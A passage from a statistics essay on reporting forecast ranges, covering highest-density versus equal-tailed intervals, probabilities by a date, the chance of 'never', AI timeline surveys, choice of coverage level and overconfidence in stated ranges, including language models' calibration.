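When a forecast has two peaks, changing the scale can reverse which scenario looks more probable. If the forecaster measures the wait from the start of 2026 in log years, ignoring the 0.2 percent chance of an earlier date, the peak near 2050 becomes taller than the one near 2030. The 50 percent region then includes parts of both scenarios, whereas in calendar years it left out the late one entirely.

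In *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, Etz, Chávez de la Peña and colleagues (2024) show how this can alter a scientific conclusion. They examine a rule of Kruschke's for testing a hypothesis. The analyst chooses a band of values that are practically the same as the hypothesis, then rejects the hypothesis if the 95 percent highest-density interval lies entirely outside the band, accepts it if the interval lies entirely inside, and withholds judgement if the two partly overlap.

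In their fictional example, three siblings test whether their hamster can smell if cheese is safe to eat. It gets 32 of 47 pieces right. The siblings all count a success rate between 47 and 53 percent as guessing, and they start from the same uniform prior. The first, a psychologist, works with probabilities, gets an interval of 0.542 to 0.800, and rejects guessing. The second, a biostatistician, works with log-odds and narrowly rejects it too. The third, a physician, works with odds, where the band for guessing is 0.887 to 1.128. The highest-density interval for the odds is 1.02 to 3.61, which overlaps the band, so the physician withholds judgement. Etz and colleagues took the hamster's numbers from an example in Kruschke's paper introducing the rule.

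A change of scale can turn a verdict into a withheld judgement, or the reverse, but it cannot turn rejection into acceptance, because if 95 percent of the probability lies outside the band on one scale, the band can hold no more than 5 percent on any other.

Etz and colleagues suggest replacing the highest-density interval with an equal-tailed one, which leads to the same conclusion on every scale. In the hamster example, the equal-tailed interval starts at a probability of about 0.54 and lies entirely outside the band on all three scales. They also point out that an analyst can skip the interval and compute the probability inside the band, which is about 2 percent here. This probability can be more informative with real data too, as in a trial of programmes to reduce cannabis use among 2,190 Australian students. The researchers reported a highest-density interval of 0.12 to 0.99 for the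 odds ratio after 36 months. It overlapped their band for no practical effect, 0.9 to 1.1, so the rule was inconclusive, but Etz and colleagues put the probability inside that band at only 4 percent.

### Whether calendar years settle the matter

Kruschke concedes that changing the scale preserves percentiles but not densities. He replies that researchers mostly choose scales because they are meaningful, so they need not care what happens on a meaningless transformed scale. The hamster example is a fair answer where several scales are in everyday use, since probabilities, odds and log-odds are each meaningful to the people who work with them. Etz and colleagues go further and argue that every scale is arbitrary, because a parameter is only a label for one of the processes that could have generated the data.

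That argument is weaker for dates, because people sign leases, pass budgets and train staff on a scale of years, and few plan in reciprocal years. Switching between years from now, calendar dates and months also leaves the highest-density interval unchanged, because a linear change of scale multiplies the density by the same factor everywhere.

Kruschke's reply is strongest for forecasts in whole years, because changing the scale doesn't alter the probability that an event happens in a particular calendar year. In the lognormal example, year 1 has a 1.9 percent chance and year 20 has a 1.4 percent chance. The smallest set of whole years that contains at least 80 percent of the probability is the first 19. A forecaster who built the model in log years would find the same 19 after adding up the probability in each year.

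But the forecaster still has to decide that years are the right blocks. Suppose the blocks double in length instead, running from 1 to 2 years, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. The most probable blocks are 4 to 8 and 8 to 16 years, with 26 percent each, followed by 2 to 4 and 16 to 32, with 16 percent each. The smallest set of blocks with at least 80 percent runs from 2 to 32 years. These blocks suit someone who cares about proportional differences. A two-year delay can ruin a plan for an event expected in three years but would hardly matter for one expected in thirty.

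Costs can determine which blocks to use. The agency with the response team pays the same for every year of duty, so it should measure in calendar years and use the highest-density region on that scale. If later years cost less in today's money, its cheapest schedule shifts towards them, because it should compare probability per pound spent instead of probability per year. Readers of a published range have many different costs, so they don't share a common scale even though they all use the same calendar.

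For quantities other than dates, it may be unclear even which unit is the everyday one. An economy that grows by 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years, and planners use both measures. A highest-density interval for the growth rate does not convert into one for the doubling time. The problem is smaller for narrow forecasts, because any smooth change of scale is nearly linear over a short range. With a log standard deviation of 0.25, the highest-density interval computed in years is 5.4 to 10.5 years, and the one computed in log years converts to 5.8 to 11.0 years.

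Some statisticians have tried to define a best-supported region that does not depend on the scale. José Bernardo, whom Etz and colleagues quote, called any feature of a distribution that changes with the scale "completely illusory". He proposed "intrinsic" intervals based on the likelihood function, which links the parameter to the data. Druilhet and Marin found a class of priors under which highest-density sets no longer depend on the scale. Etz and colleagues object that analysts may not want those priors, and that such priors may not exist for complex models. They also find Bernardo's intervals harder to compute and explain than quantiles. Both proposals need a statistical model with parameters, so neither could be applied without further assumptions when an expert has only stated a distribution over dates.

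A forecaster who publishes a highest-density interval should therefore name the scale alongside the coverage level. A reader can check "the shortest 80 percent range in calendar years" against the full distribution. Naming the scale does not make the range easier to score, for the reasons in the previous section.

### Shortest intervals from simulated draws

Many forecasting models produce a list of simulated outcomes instead of a formula, and the analyst estimates the interval from that list. For an equal-tailed interval, the analyst sorts the values and reads off two percentiles.

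The usual method for finding the shortest interval also starts by sorting the draws. With 1,000 draws and 95 percent coverage, Gelman's post compares the 50 intervals that run from the 1st value to the 951st, from the 2nd to the 952nd, and so on up to the 50th and the 1,000th. The analyst keeps the shortest. If the quantity has a natural limit, such as zero, the analyst should add that limit to the sorted draws. Otherwise the interval can never reach it, and the method loses the advantage it had in the eight-schools example.

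As the number of draws grows, this interval approaches the true shortest one. With few draws, it tends to be too short and to cover less of the distribution than it should. This happens because picking the narrowest candidate favours intervals whose draws happen to fall close together.

In the lognormal example, chance can determine which window is chosen. The true 80 percent highest-density interval leaves 0.2 percent of the probability below it, and sliding the window up until 1 percent lies below widens it by only about 0.2 years. With 1,000 draws, the estimated distance between the 80th and 81st percentiles typically varies by about that much from one simulation to the next, so the method cannot reliably distinguish the two windows.

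Liu and colleagues designed an estimator called Spin, short for "shortest probability interval", to reduce this error. It starts with the ordinary shortest interval and replaces each endpoint with a weighted average of nearby sorted draws. The weights decrease linearly on either side of the original endpoint, over a span of about √n of the n draws. Spin chooses the weights that minimise the estimated mean squared error. This removes much of the bias, but the weights still vary from sample to sample. Spin therefore resamples the draws 50 times and averages the resulting weights, which reduces the variation.

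The tests of Spin used distributions with known answers and between 100 and 2,000 draws, and each test was repeated 20,000 times. Spin had smaller errors than the ordinary shortest interval in every case, and its coverage was closer to 95 percent. For a normal distribution, Spin with 300 draws did better than the ordinary shortest interval with 500. In the eight-schools example it had smaller errors than both the ordinary shortest interval and the equal-tailed one.

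When a forecast is skewed, an equal-tailed interval can be less stable than a highest-density one, because its upper end lies further out, where draws are scarce. With 1,000 draws from the lognormal example, the standard error is about 1.6 years at the 90th percentile, where the equal-tailed interval ends, and about 0.9 years at the 80.2nd, where the highest-density interval ends. The 0.9-year figure assumes that the analyst already knows which percentile to use, and finding it adds noise.

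Liu and colleagues say that when simulation is fast, it could be simpler to double the number of draws than to use Spin. They were concerned with slow models in which successive draws resemble each other, so that hundreds of thousands of steps might provide only as much information as 500 independent draws.

Spin also assumes a single peak. An analyst who knows where to divide a distribution can apply Spin to each part separately, but a small sample may not show whether a second peak is real. Gelman later called the procedure complicated and said he didn't really trust it in general, despite its good results in the paper. In the same post, he asked for a more transparent way to compute shortest intervals, which Stan would offer as an option while keeping the equal-tailed interval as the default.

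## The case for one-sided bounds and probabilities by a date

A reader with a deadline needs the cumulative probability that the event will happen by then, which neither end of a two-sided interval usually gives. The headline could be "59 percent by year 10". A reader who has to choose a date needs a single quantile instead. Both kinds of statement also work well when the event may never happen. Their main weakness is that a single bound shows only one side of the forecast, and whoever states it chooses which side.

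### What a reader with a deadline needs

Suppose a firm is about to sign a ten-year lease on a building that it will have to leave if the event in the lognormal example happens. Leaving early would cost £100,000, and the landlord offers to waive that charge for £30,000 paid now. Ignoring interest, the waiver is worth buying if the event has more than a 30 percent chance of happening within ten years. F(10) is 59 percent, so the firm should buy it. The decision depends only on F(10), so moving probability from year 15 to year 50 would not change it.

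The 59 percent figure doesn't appear in the 80 percent equal-tailed interval, 2.2 to 28.8 years. Each end of that interval is a 90 percent one-sided bound, but a reader who sees "80 percent range" can easily conclude that the event is 80 percent likely within 28.8 years. That reader would put the chance of a later date at 20 percent, when it is 10 percent. The 80 percent one-sided bounds are 3.4 years at the lower end and 18.6 years at the upper.

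With the highest-density interval, 0.5 to 18.7 years, the same mistake matters little at the upper end, because the event is about 80 percent likely within 18.7 years. It gives a badly wrong answer at the lower end, because the chance of waiting longer than half a year is 99.8 percent.

Probabilities by a date are also easy to grade, and the referee can do it at the deadline without waiting for the event. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event has happened and 0 if it has not. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is

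q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Lower is better, so the best report is p = q.

### When a single date is enough

Some readers have no fixed deadline and must choose a date themselves. Suppose the event in the example is the approval of a product, and its manufacturer must decide now when a new production line will be ready. If the line is ready before approval, it costs the firm £1 million for each year it stands idle. If approval comes first, the firm loses £4 million of sales a year until the line is ready.

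Call the idle cost a, the cost of being late b, and the ready date x. Delaying x slightly saves idle time if approval comes after x, which has probability 1 − F(x). It adds to lost sales if approval comes before x, which has probability F(x). Per year of delay, the expected cost therefore changes by

b × F(x) − a × (1 − F(x)).

Delay pays while this is negative and stops paying when it reaches zero, at

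F(x) = a/(a + b).

The best date is the quantile at that cost ratio. Here the ratio is 1/5, so the firm should have the line ready at the 20th percentile, 3.4 years from now. If being late and being early cost the same, it would choose the median. If being late cost nine times as much as being early, it would choose the 10th percentile, which is the lower end of the 80 percent equal-tailed interval.

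| Line ready in | Point on the forecast | Expected idle cost (£m) | Expected lost sales (£m) | Total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | 10th percentile | 11.0 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| 3.4 years | 20th percentile | 10.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| 8.0 years | Median | 7.1 | 7.6 | 14.7 |
| 13.2 years | Mean | 5.1 | 20.2 | 25.3 |
| 28.8 years | 90th percentile | 2.3 | 71.5 | 73.8 |

Planning on the median would cost the firm an extra £3.7 million on average, and planning on the mean would more than double its costs. The manufacturer needs only one quantile because it is choosing one date, whereas the port that booked a berth was choosing two. The rest of the distribution affects the manufacturer's expected costs but not which date it should pick.

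This result holds only if each cost grows in proportion to the length of the miss. If being late cost a fixed amount K regardless of the delay, the firm would instead compare a with K times the chance of approval in the next year, given that approval had not yet come. No single quantile gives that chance. The result also holds only if the firm can't change the date later as news arrives.

A published bound suits only readers whose relative losses from acting too early and too late match it. The date by which an event is 90 percent likely suits someone who loses nine times as much by acting a year too soon as by acting a year too late. An operator deciding when to scrap an old system that the event will make unnecessary might be in that position, but the manufacturer would lose a lot of money by using that date.

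### When the event may never happen

The lognormal example assumes that the event will happen eventually. Many forecasters instead reserve some probability, the never-mass, for the event not happening at all. If the never-mass is m, the cumulative probability levels off at 1 − m, and quantiles above that level do not exist as dates. The equal-tailed interval at coverage c has (1 − c)/2 of the probability above it, so it ends at a date only if

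(1 − c)/2 > m.

If a forecast puts 8 percent on "never", its equal-tailed 80 percent interval has an end date because the 10 percent upper tail is larger than that 8 percent. The 90 percent interval has no end date because its upper tail is only 5 percent. The same is true of any equal-tailed interval with coverage above 84 percent.

The table below compares the original example with a version where the forecaster puts 8 percent on "never" and spreads the other 92 percent over dates in the same proportions as before. The highest-density rows rank only dates.

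| Summary | No never-mass | 8 percent never-mass |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 8.0 years | 8.9 years |
| 80 percent equal-tailed | 2.2 to 28.8 years | 2.3 to 60 years |
| 90 percent equal-tailed | 1.5 to 41.4 years | 1.6 years to no date |
| 80 percent highest-density | 0.5 to 18.7 years | 0.4 to 24.7 years |
| 90 percent highest-density | 0.3 to 28.9 years | 0.1 to 60 years |
| Probability by year 10 | 59 percent | 54 percent |
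| Probability by year 30 | 91 percent | 83 percent |

The upper end of the 80 percent equal-tailed interval doubles, because 90 of the 92 percentage points assigned to dates must now fall before it. It is also very sensitive to the never-mass. With a never-mass of 9 percent, the interval ends at 79 years, and with 10 percent it has no upper end. A reader who saw only the interval could think the forecaster had changed their mind about the dates, when they had only added a point or two to "never".

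The highest-density interval still has an end date at any coverage below 92 percent, but its definition doesn't settle whether to include "never". "Never" has a probability but no density per year, so a forecaster can't rank it against the dates. Leaving it out gives an interval of 0.4 to 24.7 years. If the forecaster instead treats "never" as the most concentrated outcome and includes it first, the dates have to supply only another 72 percent, and the interval becomes "0.5 to 17.6 years, or never".

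Probabilities by a date need no such decision. The forecaster can say "54 percent by year 10, 83 percent by year 30, and 92 percent ever", and each figure is an ordinary probability.

The never-mass also matters more as time passes without the event. By year 20, ruling out the earlier dates raises the chance of "never" from 8 percent to about 33 percent. The chance passes 10 percent after 3.7 years, and from then on a forecaster who updates in this way cannot give an end date for an 80 percent equal-tailed interval.

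Published forecasts often don't separate "later" from "never". In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The remaining third covers every later date as well as "never", so these figures give a median but no end date for an 80 percent interval. An equal-tailed interval ending in 2100 would leave a third of the probability on each side and contain only a third.

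Because the dates are fixed, Karnofsky could set the series beside estimates from very different methods.

| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's overall view | More than 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cost of training a model the size of a human brain | More than 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
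| Time and resources spent on AI so far | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The last estimate has no median before 2100, so no equal-tailed interval could end by then. Its probabilities by a given date are still easy to compare with those of the other estimates.

The one-third chance in Karnofsky's series that transformative AI won't arrive by 2100 doesn't reflect a specific argument for a long delay. In an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky described specific arguments for arrival after 2100 as close to nonexistent, and did not see how anyone could put the chance of arrival this century much below a third.

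### Conditioning on the event happening

Forecasters can avoid an open-ended range by giving dates on the assumption that the event happens. In the example with 8 percent on "never", the conditional 80 percent interval is the original one, 2.2 to 28.8 years. This interval holds only about 74 percent of the total probability (0.92 × 80 percent). The chance that the event has not happened by year 28.8 is 17 percent, with 9 percent for later dates and 8 percent for "never".

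Conditioning on the event happening is reasonable for someone asking how it would unfold, or comparing two models of its speed. But it misleads a reader with a deadline if the condition gets dropped, which can easily happen. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined the term roughly as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80 percent. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

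The institute's heading for these results gives 2050 as the median forecast but omits the condition attached to it. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80 percent gives unconditional chances of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, with an even chance in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. The remaining 20 percent covers dates from 2100 onward as well as "never". Still, lowering the chance by 2050 from 50 to 40 percent matters to anyone planning for that year.

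### Asking for years and asking for probabilities

People give inconsistent forecasts when asked for probabilities by fixed years and for years at fixed probabilities, although in theory both sets of answers describe the same cumulative curve. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has found this difference repeatedly. Its latest published results are from October 2023. It also ran a survey in 2024, and those results are still to come, according to its *FAQ*.

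*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. A randomly chosen half gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, while the other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within set numbers of years. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group asked for years put a 50 percent chance of this at 17 years, and the group asked for probabilities put it at 34.

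These figures come from curves the researchers fitted to the answers, but the raw answers show the same gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the medians for this milestone.

| Group | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Asked for years | 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years, 90% at 50 years |
| Asked for probabilities | 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20 years, 50% at 40 years |

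At 20 years, one group gave a 50 percent chance and the other gave 30 percent. A similar gap appeared for narrower milestones. Respondents asked for the probability that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50 percent. Among those asked for the year with a 50 percent chance, about 85 percent named 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. This put the 50 percent date at 2047, 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey. The two formats differed by 17 years, more than this widely reported shift in opinion. A headline such as "50 percent by 2047" should therefore include the question format, especially when readers compare it with a forecast collected in the other format. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still cites the 2047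 figure and warns that framing changes survey answers substantially.

This is a problem for equal-tailed intervals too, since a forecaster needs some method of producing the endpoints. Asking each respondent in both formats and showing them any mismatch would at least reveal the problem. The AI Impacts survey couldn't do this because it gave each respondent only one format, to avoid confusion.

### What a single bound hides

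A single bound reveals little about the rest of a forecast. In 2018 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 30 percent chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives "maybe" 2070 as its best guess for Kokotajlo's median that year, but many other medians are compatible with the bound. If the forecast for the number of years after 2018 was lognormal, the median would be about 2047 with a log standard deviation of 0.5, and about 2081 with a log standard deviation of 2.

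The speaker can also pick the side that suits their message. By Adamczewski's calculation, the combined 2023 forecast for high-level machine intelligence reaches 20 percent in 2031 and 80 percent in 2110. One speaker could warn of a one-in-five chance that it arrives by 2031, another could reassure people with a one-in-five chance that it takes until after 2110, and both would be quoting the forecast correctly. *Broad timelines* argues that much apparent disagreement about AI arises when some people stress that change could come within a few years and others stress that it will more probably take 10 or 20. Ord's own distribution supports both statements.

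There is some evidence that writers choose one side, though it concerns which question they quote. The 2023 survey also asked when machines could do every occupation, and the 50 percent date for that was 2116. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the earlier date, and one gave both. The sample is small, and the writers may have had innocent reasons, such as copying the first figure in the abstract.

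Bounds stated in words leave even more unspecified. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said AI systems would resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". "Almost certainly" could mean a 90 percent chance, which leaves a one-in-ten chance of a later date, or 99 percent, which leaves one in a hundred. "Possibly" could mean anything from a small chance to an even one. A month earlier, according to *Broad timelines*, Amodei had called 2026 to 2027 the most likely time for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. Someone who heard only the 2030 limit would not know that he expected such AI well before then.

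The usual remedy is to give two or three dates. After merging the AI Impacts survey's questions about tasks and occupations, Adamczewski recommends reporting a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103, rather than the median of 2073 alone. These dates are the ends of a 60 percent equal-tailed interval, but each has its own cumulative probability, so a reader has no reason to apply the 60 percent to one end. Adamczewski also offers a simpler version, that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This version leaves out the probability for each date, and a reader can't tell from it that there is a 40 percent chance of a date outside the range.

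Probabilities for three dates can also show the shape of a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25 percent chance that the gap between genius-level AI and superintelligence will be less than 2 years, a 50 percent chance of less than 10, and a 75 percent chance of less than 50. The 2 and 50 years are the median divided and multiplied by five, and a lognormal forecast has this symmetry. If the forecast is lognormal, its 80 percent equal-tailed interval runs from about six months to 213 years.

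Repeating the same dates also shows how a forecaster's view changes. In 2021, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project held roughly Karnofsky's view, with more than 10 percent by 2036 and a median of 2060. By July 2022, he gave about 20 percent by 2036 and a median of around 2050, still with what he called a "fat right tail". The two figures show that he had come to think early dates more likely, but he would have needed to give a probability for a third date, such as 2100, to quantify the tail.

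## Whether to report 50, 80 or 90 percent

In the lognormal example, the upper end of the equal-tailed interval rises from 15.7 years at 50 percent coverage to 41.4 years at 90 percent. A narrow range shows where the outcome is most likely to fall, but the outcome often lands outside it. Readers learn more about extreme outcomes from a wide range, though it can be too vague to plan around. Wide ranges also depend more on the tails of the forecast, which are hard to get right, and people asked for a 90 percent range usually give one that is far too narrow.

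### Reasons for choosing a level

The argument for narrow ranges is that they are more useful in ordinary life. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Mandelkern, argues that it usually makes sense to give up some accuracy to be informative. For example, a dinner guest who says "5:30ish" helps the host more than one who gives a three-hour window. A commenter on the essay replied that people can give 50 percent ranges in daily life and still widen them when asked for 90 percent ranges. The dinner example is a good reason to publish a 50 percent range, as long as the forecaster labels it as one.

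In easystats' *In defence of the 95% CI*, a developer of the bayestestR package defends the 95 percent interval. Readers tend to treat the ends of an interval as rough limits of what is plausible, and 95 percent suits that reading. It also keeps new results comparable with older ones. The developer also argues that a 95 percent interval spans about four standard deviations, so readers can convert between the two. This works for a normal curve but fails under skew. The lognormal example has a mean of 13.2 years and a standard deviation of 17.3, so two standard deviations either side of the mean gives −21 to 48 years. The actual 95 percent equal-tailed interval is 1.1 to 56.8 years.

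Richard McElreath recommends 89 percent in the textbook *Statistical Rethinking* to show that any level is arbitrary. ArviZ used to default to 94 percent for the same stated reason. But an unusual level doesn't help readers work out which level they need, and it can make forecasts harder to compare. In the example, the 89 percent interval ends almost two years before the 90 percent one.

Some evidence suggests that readers understand moderate levels better. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 194 students ranges for the annual rainfall of fictitious towns. The ranges had coverage of 60, 75, 90 or 95 percent, but all implied nearly the same normal distribution. The students then estimated the chance that rainfall would fall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. Their estimates were less accurate after a 95 percent range than after a 75 percent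 one, and more often implied a distribution that was too spread out or flat. This may be because many people would be surprised by how little probability the tails hold. For example, cutting two inches from each side of a range that extends 12 inches either side of the average lowers its coverage only from 95 to 90 percent. The study used symmetric distributions, so it doesn't show how readers handle skewed ones.

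A forecaster can avoid choosing a single level by publishing two. *Bayesian Analysis with Python*, a textbook, notes that analysts often show a 50 percent interval alongside a 95 percent one. Readers can also use the pair to judge how heavy the tails are. In the lognormal example, the upper end of the 50 percent interval is 1.96 times the median, and that of the 95 percent interval is 7.1 times the median. On a log scale, the 95 percent endpoint is 2.9 times as far from the median as the 50 percent endpoint, as it is for any lognormal. A much larger ratio would indicate a heavier tail than a lognormal's.

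Some estimation tools set the level for their users. Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain quantities, converts a range typed as "low to high" into a distribution, according to Guesstimate's *Input Types*. Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, accepts ranges in the same form. An edit to its documentation, *Fixed 95->90*, changed the stated level from 95 to 90 percent. Suppose a user enters the example's 80 percent range, 2.2 to 28.8 years, into a program that treats ranges as 90 percent intervals and fits a lognormal. The log standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.78, the mean falls from 13.2 to 10.8 years, and the chance of waiting longer than 28.8 years falls from 10 to 5 percent.

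### What a higher level costs under skew

In the lognormal example, moving from 80 to 90 percent coverage makes the range start about eight months earlier, at 1.5 years instead of 2.2, and end more than twelve years later, at 41.4 years instead of 28.8. The shift is larger at the late end because both ends move by the same factor, 1.44.

The lower the density at the interval's upper end, the more years each extra percentage point of probability adds. At 28.8 years the density is 0.6 percent per year, so another point adds about 1.6 years. At 41.4 years the density is 0.25 percent per year, so another point adds about four years.

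| Coverage | Equal-tailed interval (years) | Years per extra point at the upper end | Standard error of the upper end, 1,000 draws (years) | Upper end with a heavier tail (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 to 15.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 14.6 |
| 80% | 2.2 to 28.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 28.8 |
| 90% | 1.5 to 41.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 50.4 |
| 95% | 1.1 to 56.8 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 96.5 |

The same low density makes a far quantile hard to estimate by simulation. If a model produces n independent draws, the share that falls below the true p-quantile varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing by the density f(q) at the quantile q turns that error in probability into an error in years:

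standard error ≈ √(p(1−p)/n) / f(q).

With 1,000 draws, the share below the true 95th percentile typically varies by 0.7 percentage points. Each percentage point there spans about four years, so the estimated 95th percentile has a standard error of 2.8 years. At the 5th and 10th percentiles, the standard error is only about 0.1 years.

Taking more draws reduces this error and takes little computing time. Squiggle's online editor started at 1,000 samples when the language was first released for testing, and *Squiggle early access* advises users to raise the number for final results. Its example graphs used a million. With that many draws, the standard error at the example's 95th percentile falls to about a month.

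More draws estimate the ends of a model's ranges more exactly, but they don't show whether the model has the right tail shape. The last column of the table replaces the lognormal with a distribution that has the same median and 80 percent range, but in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This resembles a normal distribution in the middle but has much heavier tails. The upper end of the 50 percent range moves by only about a year, while the 90 percent range ends nine years later and the 95 percent range ends 40 years later.

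To choose between the two models, a forecaster would need evidence about the slowest few percent of cases, which is rarely available for new technologies. The upper end of a 90 or 95 percent range can therefore depend largely on which family of distributions the forecaster chose. An 80 percent range depends less on that choice, but a reader who must prepare for very late outcomes still needs quantiles beyond that range, preferably computed under more than one assumption about the tail.

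### How often stated ranges contain the outcome

When people state ranges from their own judgement, the level they name is a poor guide to how often the range will contain the truth. In a 1969 study, Alpert and Raiffa found that people's 50 percent ranges contained the true value only about a third of the time.

The way a researcher asks for a range affects its width. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked some people for a single 80 percent range and others for two separate 90 percent bounds, which should produce the same pair of numbers. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in that study were more overconfident when they gave a single range. For a comparison of this kind, Mandelkern cites hit rates of 39 percent for single ranges and 57 percent for separate limits.

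People also barely widen their ranges when asked for a much higher confidence level, as Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found in five experiments on general-knowledge questions, reported in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*. When asked afterwards how likely a 90 percent range was to be right, people sometimes said 50 percent or less, and the actual hit rates were lower still. People were less overconfident when they gave 50 percent ranges or chose their own level. They gave wider ranges when asked for the lower and upper limits separately.

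The evidence on 50 percent ranges is mixed, although these results seem to favour a 50 percent headline. Budescu and Du (2007) found that 90 percent ranges were too narrow, 70 percent ranges about right and 50 percent ranges too wide. Alpert and Raiffa, however, had found 50 percent ranges much too narrow. If the width of people's ranges barely changes with the requested level, how well calibrated a level looks may depend mainly on how hard the questions are.

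People may give narrow ranges because they leave out part of their uncertainty. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's stated distributions are roughly as spread out as the real-world quantities they describe, but don't include the added uncertainty of not knowing where the real distribution is centred. This is consistent with *Wide of the Mark*, which reports that people's stated distributions are too wide when they judge chance events with known distributions. People don't have to guess where the distribution lies in those tasks, but a forecaster of a new technology does, so the forecaster's range is more likely to be too narrow.

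Several remedies change the question rather than adjust the answer. In a dissertation, Haran divided the whole scale into bins and asked people to give each one a probability, with the total fixed at 100 percent. Ranges calculated from these answers contained the true value significantly more often than ranges people stated directly, either as 90 percent ranges or as 5th and 95th percentiles. The order of the questions seems to matter less. In their own experiments, Mandel and colleagues found that calibration was the same whether people gave a best estimate before or after the range.

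Gelman suggests correcting the answer instead, in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). The forecaster writes down an instinctive range and assumes it has the one-third hit rate of Alpert and Raiffa's subjects. On a normal curve, a third of the probability lies within 0.43 standard deviations of the centre and half lies within 0.67. The forecaster therefore multiplies the width by about 1.5 to get a 50 percent range, then triples that width to get a 95 percent range. For positive quantities, the forecaster widens the range on a log scale. An instinctive range of 4.1 to 15.7 years would become 2.9 to 22 years at 50 percent and 0.4 to 166 years at 95 percent.

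The second step assumes the tails are normal on the log scale. With the heavier tail in the table, the multiplier from 50 to 95 percent would be 4.2 instead of 3. The psychologist Jon Baron told Gelman that no mathematical correction would work consistently, though changing how people think about the question might help a lot. A forecaster who has already widened the range to allow for overconfidence could also widen it twice.

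Experience and feedback do not remove overconfidence. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that a study of 16,559 forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a survey of economists, found average confidence of 53 percent and a success rate of 23 percent. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes a study of the same survey from 1982 to 2022 by the economist Marco Del Negro. On the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, the researchers say that forecasters' stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors for horizons up to a year, but not beyond. Neither study covers horizons of decades, where forecasters get far less feedback.

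Language models' 90 percent ranges also contain the answer less than 90 percent of the time. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions whose numerical answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search a collection of news articles before giving a 90 percent range. The share of ranges that contained the answer varied from 61.5 percent for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since then may come closer to 90 percent.

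The coverage level requested in the prompt made some difference. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the answer 75 percent of the time when the prompt asked for 90 percent coverage and 68 percent of the time when it named no level. Three other models gave wider ranges as the requested level rose from 80 to 95 percent, but not wide enough, and the gap between requested and actual coverage grew. Most models also did worse on large quantities, with hit rates above 80 percent for answers between 1 and 10 but below 65 percent for answers above 100,000.

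In an earlier test of smaller models, Epstein and colleagues found that coverage hardly changed with the level requested. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63 percent of the time when 90 percent was requested, 59 percent at 95 and 64 percent at 99. The researchers propose that a model works from a random slice of its own distribution and treats that slice as the whole. If so, a user who wants a 90 percent range could ask the same question many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits.

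### Checking a forecaster's record

A short record says little about whether a forecaster's 90 percent ranges are too narrow. Out of 20 independent ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should miss two on average. The chances of exactly zero, one, two and three misses follow from the binomial distribution, so

P(4 or more misses) = 1 − (0.122 + 0.270 + 0.285 + 0.190) = 0.133.

A rule that called anyone with four misses overconfident would therefore wrongly accuse 13 percent of calibrated forecasters.

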